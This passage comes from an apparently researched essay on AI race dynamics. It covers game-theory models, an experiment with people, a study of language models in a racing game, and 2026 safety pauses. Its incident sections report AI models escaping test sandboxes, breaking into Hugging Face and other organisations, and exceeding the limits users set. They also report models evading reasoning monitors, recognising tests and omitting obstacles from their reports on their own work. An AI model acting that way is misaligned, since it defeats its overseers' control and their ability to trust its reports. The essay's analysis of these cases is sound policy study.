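To compare them, Gan calculates the "value of a month", which is how much one more month of delay reduces the total hazard over the whole period. Delay gives safety researchers more time to learn, which makes every later system less dangerous, but it also prolongs exposure to the systems that already exist. At the racing speed, the extra knowledge reduces the hazard by 10.8% and the extra exposure increases it by 2.6%, so the value of a month is about 8.3% (the figures are rounded). This value falls as the companies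 slow down.

A company that finishes a month earlier gains 0.25% from getting its payoff sooner and about 2.5% from a better chance of winning the prize, so it gives up about 2.75% by waiting a month. But if only one of the three companies waits, the total hazard falls by only a third as much as if all three did. A company is therefore willing to wait only if the value of a month is at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

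Under the common rule, all three companies wait together, so waiting does not change anyone's chance of winning the prize and reduces the hazard by the full amount. Delay is then worthwhile whenever the value of a month is above 0.25%.

Gan also calculates what would happen if only one of the two forces were present. The 37 months in this table comes from applying his formula to the share he reports:

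| Forces at work | Value of a month needed for delay | Research share | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The race adds 69 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, bringing it to 75%. The share of that increase due to the contest depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk to 12%, which eliminates 91% of the increase. Removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and removing the contest then eliminates the remaining 39% of the increase. The average of the contest's two shares is 65%.

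The forces multiply, so neither order is more correct than the other, and the contest has no single correct share of the increase. The contest makes the required value of a month 11 times as large and the externality makes it three times as large, so together they make it 33 times as large.

The individual rows are more useful for policy than the shares. If a law made each company bear the whole cost of the danger it created but left the contest in place, the companies would slow down a lot and still face a 33% chance of catastrophe.

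### What Gan's figures assume

The 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed is an assumption. Gan takes it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose numbers are judgements, and treats it as the upper end of a range. He also repeats the calculation with a 25% chance. The common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%, so the gap is 21 percentage points instead of 69. Removing the contest closes 69% of this smaller gap if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second, an average of 44%. On average, the contest therefore matters more than the externality in the 75% scenario and less in the 25% scenario.

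Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and then sets the strength of the contest so that this speed is their best choice. Discounting and the externality together justify a required value of only 0.75% a month, so the contest has to supply the other 7.5%. If real companies hurry for some other reason, such as executives who think the danger is much smaller than 75%, Gan would still attribute their speed to the contest. The figures are therefore not evidence that companies race mainly for the prize.

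In Gan's model, the contest is not especially fierce. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. A seven-week lead, about the median at the frontier, would raise its chance of beating two evenly matched rivals from 33% to 36%. But the results are very sensitive to the strength of the contest, which nobody has measured. If it were half as strong, companies would use 8% of their computing power for research and the risk would be 49%. If it were twice as strong, they would use 95%, the most the model allows, and the risk would be 81%.

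In some scenarios, companies would not move at the assumed speed, however strong or weak the contest between them. This happens if takeoff at full speed would take less than about 13 months or if the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%. In the low-risk case, companies would use more than half their computing power for research even without a prize to win, because they prefer to be paid sooner.

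### What one company's restraint achieves

Suppose one of the three companies adopts the 0.06% share on its own. In the 75% scenario, Gan finds that its rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%, a drop about 27% as large as the one the common rule would achieve. Most of this drop occurs because one of three sources of danger has almost disappeared. If the rivals ignored the restraint, the risk would still fall to about 61%.

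When one company slows down, whether its rivals do the same depends on how large the prize is compared with what a company is worth if it survives without winning. If the prize is smaller than Gan assumes, rivals would respond to a modest slowdown by speeding up.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about leading by example. In UChicago Harris (2026), a summary of their research, they say that if one company can convincingly commit to investing more in safety and moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Since the models give different predictions about how rivals respond, a company would be unwise to slow down mainly in the hope that others will follow. It might still slow down to remove its own share of the danger.

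In Gan's model, a promise by all three companies to adopt the 0.06% share would not hold. At that speed, another month of delay is worth only 0.25%, far below the 8.3% that a company would need, so each would gain by speeding up again. Gan's companies choose their research shares once and cannot punish a rival that breaks its word. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can punish such a rival, and a promise can hold if racing is dangerous enough to the companies themselves. This difference is the main reason the two models give such different impressions of voluntary restraint.

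A rule that covers only safety spending would reduce risk much less than one that also limits speed. If every company had to use 25% of its computing power for safety, racing companies would use all of the remaining 75% for capability research. The risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%, or to 4.1% if a common rule also limited their speed. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, will not slow the race.

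### More companies

In Gan's main scenario, the risk from the race rises from 53% with two companies to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Each new company brings its own computing power, so the industry as a whole gets larger.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same pattern with a fixed amount of resources, so the result does not depend on whether newcomers bring extra resources.

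Their model also suggests that limiting companies' resources can backfire. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner on average, but whether it raises or lowers the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives depends on whether the market exceeds the critical size, above which companies expect to lose from achieving AGI but race anyway. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few companies, because they can then spend more on both safety and capability. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. If a government restricted computing power without considering how many companies shared the market, it might slow the race but make it more dangerous.

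The model is one way to explain why some executives ask for regulation while investing billions in faster development. Bueno de Mesquita points out that they need not be acting out of public spirit. A company can benefit from a rule that slows it down if the rule also relieves the pressure to keep up with its rivals.

### What happens if companies copy whoever is doing well

All these models assume that companies work out their best choices. *To regulate or not* instead uses evolutionary game theory, in which developers tend to copy whoever earns more and occasionally try something else. It simulates 100 developers who compete in pairs. Some always take precautions, some never do, and others take precautions in the first round and then copy what their rival did in the previous round.

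Suppose skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and AI is so close that the final prize matters far more than earnings along the way. A reckless developer loses everything in a disaster with probability *p*. Two developers share the prize equally if both are careful or both are reckless, but the reckless pair finish in two-thirds of the time, so each earns on average 1.5(1 − *p*) times as much per unit of time. Two careful developers therefore do better than two reckless ones if *p* is above one-third.

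Careful behaviour does not spread at that point, because a reckless developer takes the whole prize from a careful rival. If half the population is careful and half is reckless, a careful developer gets half the prize against another careful one and nothing against a reckless one, or a quarter on average. A reckless developer gets the whole prize against a careful one and half against another reckless one, or three-quarters on average. After adjusting for its greater speed (a factor of 1.5) and the risk of disaster (*p*), the reckless developer gets ¾ × 1.5(1 − *p*), which is less than a quarter only if *p* is above about 0.78.

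In general, for a developer that becomes *s* times as fast by skipping precautions, the two thresholds are 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*). The paper calls the range between them the dilemma zone, where developers would be better off if all were careful, but copying successful rivals makes them reckless. At *p* = 0.6, a population of reckless developers earns 40% less than a careful one. Regulation helps in this zone, but above it developers become careful without regulation.

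The "innovation zone" lies below the dilemma zone. There, the paper concludes, unsafe development is better for everyone and regulation could do harm. At *p* = 0.3, reckless developers accept a 30% chance of losing everything in return for 5% higher average earnings. That might be reasonable if the disaster were bankruptcy, but it would be a terrible bargain if the disaster killed people outside the race. The paper's measure of social welfare would not count those deaths, because it covers only the developers' earnings.

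Developers who copy their rivals' last move do not change these thresholds. In a short race, a developer who starts out careful against a reckless rival falls behind in the first round, and retaliating later does not win back the prize. If AI is a long way off, earnings from each round matter more than the final prize, and careful developers can take over the population. Retaliating works better than always being careful if outsiders rarely detect reckless behaviour, but it is a mistake if detection is common, because the retaliator may be caught too.

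### Where the assumptions decide the answer

In all the models, danger to the companies themselves can make them hold back, but often only at a higher level than the one at which they would all benefit from restraint. With the invented numbers used above for Fudenberg and Koh's model, the lower level is 0.10 and the higher is 0.25. In *To regulate or not*, they are 0.33 and 0.78. Between the two levels, companies may race even though they would all prefer a slower pace. Below the lower level, companies would rather race, and only someone outside the race has a reason to stop them.

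In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can close this gap by themselves because they watch each other and respond, but in Gan's model they cannot, because they never get a chance to respond. Real companies can observe rivals' releases and change their plans within months, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's approach. But their model has only two companies, and trust is harder to sustain among several.

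A more serious weakness is that both models let safety improve at a steady rate while capability stands still. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threshold keeps rising during a pause, and in Gan's, researchers learn as much in a month from weak systems as from strong ones. Gan finds that if safety did not improve during a delay, companies would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule, because delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems. The real rate of safety progress during a pause is probably somewhere between these two cases. Researchers can learn a lot from existing AI systems, but some problems may appear only in more capable ones, and a long pause would then achieve less than the two models suggest.

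The companies in these models also agree about how dangerous AI is. If they disagreed, with cutoffs of 0.10 and 0.25, a company that estimated the hazard at 0.05 would race whatever its rival promised, and a rival that estimated it at 0.15 would then race too. Better evidence about the danger could therefore help more than a promise from the rival, because it might persuade the first company that pacing is in its own interest.

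## Does competition make people and companies less careful in practice?

The models above assume that rivals choose their best strategy or copy whoever earned more, but real people may do neither. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of strangers run a small race for money and recorded how often the players took risks.

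### How the experiment worked

Each participant played a company developing a new technology. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds. After that, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. Players could see each other's past moves, progress and risk.

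The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 points each. In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6.

A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner who chose Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20% chance of a setback if the maximum was 60%.

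In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect 61 points each if the maximum risk were 10%, but only 27 if it were 60% and 7 if it were 90%. At the two higher levels, players would do much better if both chose Safe.

But a player can beat a rival who always chooses Safe by making a single Unsafe move. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, one Unsafe move in nine rounds carries a risk of only 10%, and it raises the player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99. The teams in the 2013 model face the same temptation to be slightly less careful than their rivals.

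### People hardly responded to the size of the risk

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses, publishing them before collecting the data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's willingness to accept risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to predict who would choose Unsafe.

The data supported neither hypothesis. People chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choices in the gambling task did not predict their choices in the race.

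The experimenters later added the group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. (One caption in the paper reverses this difference, but the averages are clear.) The difference is barely statistically significant, and it may partly reflect who took part. The three groups played at different times, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups are no longer significant.

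An evolutionary model of this game in which players strongly tend to copy whoever earns more predicts Unsafe rates of about 99%, 98% and 2% at the three levels of risk, quite different from the data. Fernández Domingos and Han get much closer by assuming that players respond only weakly to differences in earnings. The sharp thresholds in *To regulate or not* come from the same kind of model, so real people would probably not change their behaviour so abruptly at those levels of risk.

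### A rival's last move mattered more

After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. This exploratory analysis is weaker evidence than a preregistered test, because someone who checks many patterns will find some by chance. Their regressions cover 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards.

The clearest pattern is that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. Among players who had just chosen Safe in a roughly level race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after an Unsafe move by the rival (coefficient 0.607). A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65% of the time.

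The preregistered type of regression gives a weaker result. Its coefficient of 0.282 multiplies the odds by only about 1.3 and narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. This regression allows each pair its own general tendency towards Unsafe play, so some of the stronger result may reflect differences between pairs rather than players reacting to each other's last move. But the experimenters matched strangers, so pairs may also have come to differ because the players influenced each other in the first few rounds. The true effect of a rival's move could plausibly be anywhere between the two estimates.

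The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a lead of one step reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. But this result is significant only if the regression includes the player's first-round choice, and then only just (p = 0.048). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again.

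The game's rules may also explain why people who were behind took risks. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could collect the higher earnings from Unsafe moves without worrying about one. In the 2013 model, too, a team's precautions matter only if it wins.

### Why the experiment does not settle the question

In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt rivals and everyone else. This difference could bias the results in either direction. In the 2013 model, teams are more careful when a failure ruins only the team responsible, so the experiment might make racing look safer than it is. But some people who gamble with their own £2 would be more careful if they could hurt someone else.

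A bigger problem is that every participant had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the risk but not the competition, so they cannot say how much less often people would have chosen Unsafe without it. A comparison group could have made the same choices alone, with the prize guaranteed unless they suffered a setback. At a maximum risk of 60% or 90%, such a player would earn the most on average by always choosing Safe. Competition would explain most of the risk-taking if people playing alone chose Unsafe 10% of the time, but it would not be the main cause if they still chose it half the time, perhaps because they misunderstood the odds or found Safe boring.

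### Language models in the same race

AI systems might also make decisions for competing organisations. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam, Fernández Domingos, Han and colleagues (2026) gave the same two-player game to seven language models.

The models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 chose it 33% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, close to the human rate of 56%. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

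Players with similar averages can behave differently. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, so it was much more sensitive to risk than people were. Its moves also matched its opponent's, but only because both were reacting to the same level of risk. Claude Sonnet 5 was more like the human players, in that its rival's previous move was the best predictor of its next one.

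The instructions mattered even more than the choice of model. Pham and colleagues told some models how their company's executive felt about risk, using a six-level scale. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. An organisation that used a language model to plan its strategy could therefore get cautious or reckless advice by changing a sentence in the prompt.

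It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The seven models may have understood the game better, but without testing them, the comparison is better evidence that models differ than that any of them is inclined to race.

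### What the Hugging Face incident revealed

Companies are harder to study, partly because outsiders seldom see how a company decides that it has tested a system enough. Employees of AI companies argued in a July 2026 statement that no company can easily slow down alone. They know the pressure firsthand, but a statement like this doesn't show which precautions a company has given up.

Staff departures are even weaker evidence. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported that Miles Brundage had left the company, following several other safety researchers. A company that put speed first might well lose such people, but people also change jobs for many other reasons.

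A serious failure in July 2026 is more informative, because OpenAI later described its precautions in some detail. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack computer systems. According to the company, the models were running with reduced safeguards, and an internal research model was mainly responsible for the failure. The models communicated through channels they were not supposed to use, exploited weaknesses in shared computer systems and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that they also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

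According to an early account by OpenAI (2026), the test was not supposed to give the models direct internet access. The company then shut down the research model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it.

In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company acknowledged that it had not previously monitored every training run and every other use of its models with tools, such as programs that can run code. It had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for good results.)

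OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored work requires. With a fixed amount of computing power, the company would get about 17% less of that work done. This is an unusually concrete example of a safety tax, which a rival could avoid by skipping the monitoring.

OpenAI's earlier decision not to monitor everything fits the theory that competition makes developers less careful. But a simpler possible explanation is that the company did not realise how dangerous the unmonitored work was. A company with no rivals might have made the same mistake, especially if it also wanted to save 20% of its computing power.

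Other leading companies had similar failures. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by Anthropic's Claude at three organisations, by Google's Gemini at three companies and by Meta's Muse at one. Several happened during tests of hacking skills, and Meta blamed a misconfigured test. Hurried staff probably make more such mistakes, but four companies could also have had the same problem because a capable hacking system is hard to contain and nobody had much practice.

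### When a faster design is harder to monitor

A dispute at OpenAI over model design is closer to the trade-off in the theory. Current reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people or other AI systems can check those steps for signs of trouble. A model designed to do more of this reasoning without writing it out might perform better but would be harder to monitor.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had raised concerns about such designs, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to October 1. OpenAI said it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this.

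The firings prove little about competition, because the reason for them is disputed. A point both sides accept is more useful evidence. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's research leaders agreed with the three that keeping models easy to monitor "requires an industrywide commitment, including from OpenAI." It would be odd to say this if a company could keep its own models easy to monitor without a competitive disadvantage.

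Later results suggest that the problem is getting worse. According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI released it anyway in November, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

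### The pauses of August and September

The companies have also slowed down on several occasions. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, while smaller runs and tests continued. The company said stricter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

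OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On August 7 it concluded that its then-unreleased model Astra might be good enough at hacking to reach the highest danger level in its safety policy, and it suspended some work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model's development specifically because of its hacking ability. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also moved resources towards safety.

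Anthropic paused some of its work after it found that Claude had broken into outside organisations. By September 1, it had resumed most of that work with new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). One safeguard monitors what a model does during a task and automatically blocks apparent attempts to escape (Fortune, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

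OpenAI paused again later that month, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This pause was broader and covered the training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on October 1, 11 days after the pause began.

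The pause was short, but OpenAI used some of it for safety work. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet, and OpenAI says it fixed those flaws before it resumed training. It also barred internet access during training.

It is less clear that the work was sufficient. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. On October 22, three weeks after training resumed, the groups said they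 had not verified the fixes.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On September 28, OpenAI announced it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks but did not reliably stay within the limits users set. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying it "didn't quite meet the bar."

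This decision is better evidence of restraint than the training pauses, because OpenAI acted on its own test results and gave up a product that was nearly ready for sale. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to give it up. Customers don't want an AI assistant that exceeds its instructions, and a public failure so soon after the Hugging Face attack would have been very embarrassing.

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the release came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, and that OpenAI advertised that the model had beaten Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work. OpenAI was clearly still competing, though the timing may be a coincidence.

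Seven weeks of extra work did not produce a model clearly better behaved than the one already on sale. OpenAI's safety report, as quoted by thezvi, found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. A comparison with GPT-6.1 Astra would show what the delay achieved, and GPT-6.2 Astra may be a large improvement on that model.

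### A delay without an incident

The earlier slowdowns whose causes are known all followed an incident or a worrying test result, but Anthropic's next one did not. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data.

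*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says that no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted to protect the model better against theft and do more work on alignment. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

*A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to teams working on safety and related problems, and that more than 100 other employees were in the process of moving. The company continued its smaller research projects, which Amodei acknowledges will make up for some of the lost time. The delay was still ongoing in early December, and Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied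 by January.

This is the best evidence against the view that competition makes voluntary restraint impossible. It is also roughly what the 2013 model predicts for a leader. Anthropic had set a new record on Epoch AI's index weeks earlier and could tolerate some delay. Similar restraint by a company that had just fallen behind would be stronger evidence.

Even so, Anthropic took less care than its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, so that AI systems cannot immediately speed up their own improvement. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) notes that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and attributes the difference to pressure from competitors and investors. Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

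### How much did the delays cost?

Comparing these delays with the median lead at the frontier, about seven weeks, gives a rough idea of how large the sacrifices were. The table covers the delays whose approximate length is known.

| What the company held back | What prompted it | Length | Share of a seven-week lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models for release | Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | 2 weeks | 29% |
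| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | A model reached the internet | 11 days | 22% |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in the company's own tests | About 7 weeks until the replacement | About 100% |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | No incident | At least 6 weeks | At least 86% |

These percentages probably overstate how far a pause sets a company back. The company can continue other work during the pause, and a delay in one stage of training may not delay the finished product by as much. OpenAI paused in August, and GPT-6 Astra still shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October. Short pauses therefore seem feasible even in a close race, which weakens the excuse that a company cannot stop for two weeks to fix a known problem.

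If Anthropic extended its delay to six months while its rivals continued, it could fall well behind the other American companies and perhaps behind the best Chinese ones too. No pause so far has tested whether a company would accept that.

### Separating competition from other causes

Nobody can observe OpenAI or Anthropic without rivals, so the record cannot show how careful they would otherwise have been. A company with no competitors would still have investors who want a quick return, and its engineers could still be overconfident. It might also face less pressure to fix its mistakes, because unhappy customers could not switch to a competitor.

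The pauses also have more than one possible explanation. A company might stop after an attack because its leaders are worried about a catastrophe, or because they fear lawsuits and new laws. If they mainly fear public consequences, companies will be quickest to correct failures that outsiders can see. They would have less reason to give up a faster design that was harder to monitor.

Statements by executives provide some evidence. In the essay that KTVU quotes, Amodei gives competition as one of his reasons for not stopping altogether, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." He also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely. Executives have an interest in blaming rivals for their own speed, so their explanations deserve some scepticism. But Amodei was announcing a costly delay at the time, which makes his explanation harder to dismiss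 as an excuse.

Competition probably does make AI companies less careful, mainly by limiting how long they will pause and how much performance they will give up for safety. The size of the effect is unknown. Companies could make it easier to measure by publishing how long they tested each model and which planned tests they dropped. Researchers could then check whether testing gets shorter in the weeks after a rival's release, and whether companies with a comfortable lead test for longer than those that have just lost their lead.

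## Does secrecy make a race more or less dangerous?

Whether secrecy makes a race more dangerous depends partly on what a developer hides. In some theoretical models, rivals are more careful when they know less about each other, while in others secrecy stops them from slowing down together. If companies published how long they tested each AI model, outsiders could measure the effect of competition more easily, but rivals would read the same records.

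| What a developer can hide | Main reason to publish it | Main reason not to |
|---|---|---|
| How capable its systems are | Rivals can check whether it is keeping a promise to slow down | A rival that learns it is close behind may cut its precautions |
| How it builds them | Nobody gets a lead from a discovery that everyone has | Less careful developers catch up sooner |
| How it makes them safe | Other developers can be safe at a lower cost | Attackers may learn how to get around the safeguards |
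| What has gone wrong | Others can fix the same fault before it does more harm | Companies that expect lawsuits may look less hard for faults |

A developer can decide separately whether to disclose each of these. For example, it can publish a test score without explaining how it trained the model, or describe a monitoring method without releasing the model. The case for openness is strongest for failures and most safety methods, because publishing them mainly helps people trying to prevent harm. It is weakest for building methods, because publishing those helps careful and reckless developers equally. The theory is most divided on disclosing capability.

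### Can ignorance calm a race?

The argument for hiding capabilities comes from the 2013 race model. If all capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival must cut its precautions to stay ahead. Secrecy gives the leader less reason to do so, because it doesn't know the rival is close. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a race between two states, repeats the claim that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes a catastrophe more likely.

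The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this claim only under some conditions. They would encourage teams to share more when skill matters little and enmity is low, and to keep their knowledge private when either is higher. They concede in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust and so make agreements harder to reach.

The 2013 model leaves out luck, since the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states developing a dangerous military technology. A state's performance is still its capability minus its safety level. If it leads its rival by *d*, it wins with probability:

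1/(1 + exp(−*md*))

Here *m* is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably better performance leads to victory. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 73% if *m* is 5 and 88% if *m* is 10. If *m* is infinite, the better performer always wins, as in the 2013 model.

When states publish their capabilities, those that discover they are far apart compete less, but those that discover they are close cut their precautions sharply.

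The second effect is easiest to see when two states know that they are equally capable. Suppose both choose safety *s*. If one cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε*m*/4. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, where *e* is enmity, so the expected gain is ε*mse*/4. The expected loss is ε/2, because the state wins half the time and its technology is now less safe. Setting the two equal gives:

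*s* = 2/(*em*)

With enmity of 0.9, both states choose safety of 0.22 if *m* is 10. They choose 0.44 if *m* is 5, and complete safety if *m* is below about 2.2. Luck therefore makes a close race much safer, because skimping on safety gives a state less of an advantage.

Luck has less effect on a state's choices when the state does not know how far apart it and its rival are. It has to consider every possible gap, and at most of those gaps a small cut in safety would not change who wins anyway. So as luck becomes more important, states become careful faster when information is public than when it is private.

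Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer when decisiveness (*m*) is low, but private information can be safer when decisiveness is high. In their main example, with enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public and private information are equally risky when *m* is 6. At that level, a state that gives up a tenth of full precautions against an equal rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 65%.

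Even above that point, secrecy about capability lowers the risk in this example only when luck has a small but real effect on who wins. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the 2013 model's formulas give a risk of 49.5% at the same enmity and maximum capability, whether capabilities are public or private.

It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. The lead has changed hands often, and companies that lost it have stayed in business and regained it. A small advantage today therefore does not seem to settle the contest, which favours openness about capability. But Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology nears completion and researchers become surer of what will work. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still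 published important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast the remaining work fairly accurately, and it spent far more money on speeding it up.

### What rivals imagine when they cannot see

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four historical cases:

| | The leader was far ahead, or seemed to be | The rivals were close |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities were private** | Missile race of the 1950s: the United States rushed | South Africa's nuclear programme: no race followed |
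| **Capabilities were public** | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: most states did not try to catch up | Space race: the United States rushed after Sputnik |

South Africa is their best example of secrecy preventing a race. It assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990, but its rivals did not know how far it had got and did not respond with programmes of their own. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in October 1957, and the United States, which had treated its satellite programme as a low priority, put a satellite into orbit four months later.

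The missile race shows how secrecy can make a race more dangerous. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

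The researchers chose these cases to fit the model, so the cases illustrate it but don't test it. The model also assumes that a state that cannot see its rival's capability still knows how likely each level is, whereas in the missile race the Air Force had the odds badly wrong. Albert Einstein made a similar point about the atomic bomb in 1947, when he said he would have done nothing for it if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. A developer that fears the worst about a hidden rival may cut more precautions than one that can see how close the rival is.

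### Why hidden progress undermines a slowdown

So far, rivals have used information only to learn how close they are. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study how rivals can also use it to check whether each is keeping to a slower pace. In this version of their model, a company deploys a new capability after a fixed lag, *L*, and its rivals can't see the capability until then. Only deployed systems earn money or create danger.

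Suppose two companies are both advancing at the safe speed, and each will race forever if it sees the other go faster. One company secretly switches to full speed. Its rival sees the company's new models only after a one-year lag, so it keeps to the safe speed for that year. If the safe speed is half of full speed, the cheating company can build a lead worth six months of full-speed work.

The rival then discovers the faster model and starts to race. But it can't go faster than the company that cheated, so it never closes the gap. The cheating company earns more than its rival until a disaster ends both companies' profits. A longer lag before discovery gives the cheating company a larger permanent lead and delays its punishment, so cheating becomes more attractive.

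The example used earlier for this model shows how much the lag matters. With a hazard of 0.15 a year above the safety threshold, keeping the slower pace is worth five years of current profit to each company. Cheating is worth:

10 − 6 × exp(−0.1*L*)

This comes to 4 years of profit if rivals notice at once, 4.6 with a one-year lag and 5.1 with a two-year lag. (Both values start from the date when the choice first affects profits.) The slowdown therefore holds only if the lag is shorter than about 22 months. The same calculation at other hazards gives these limits:

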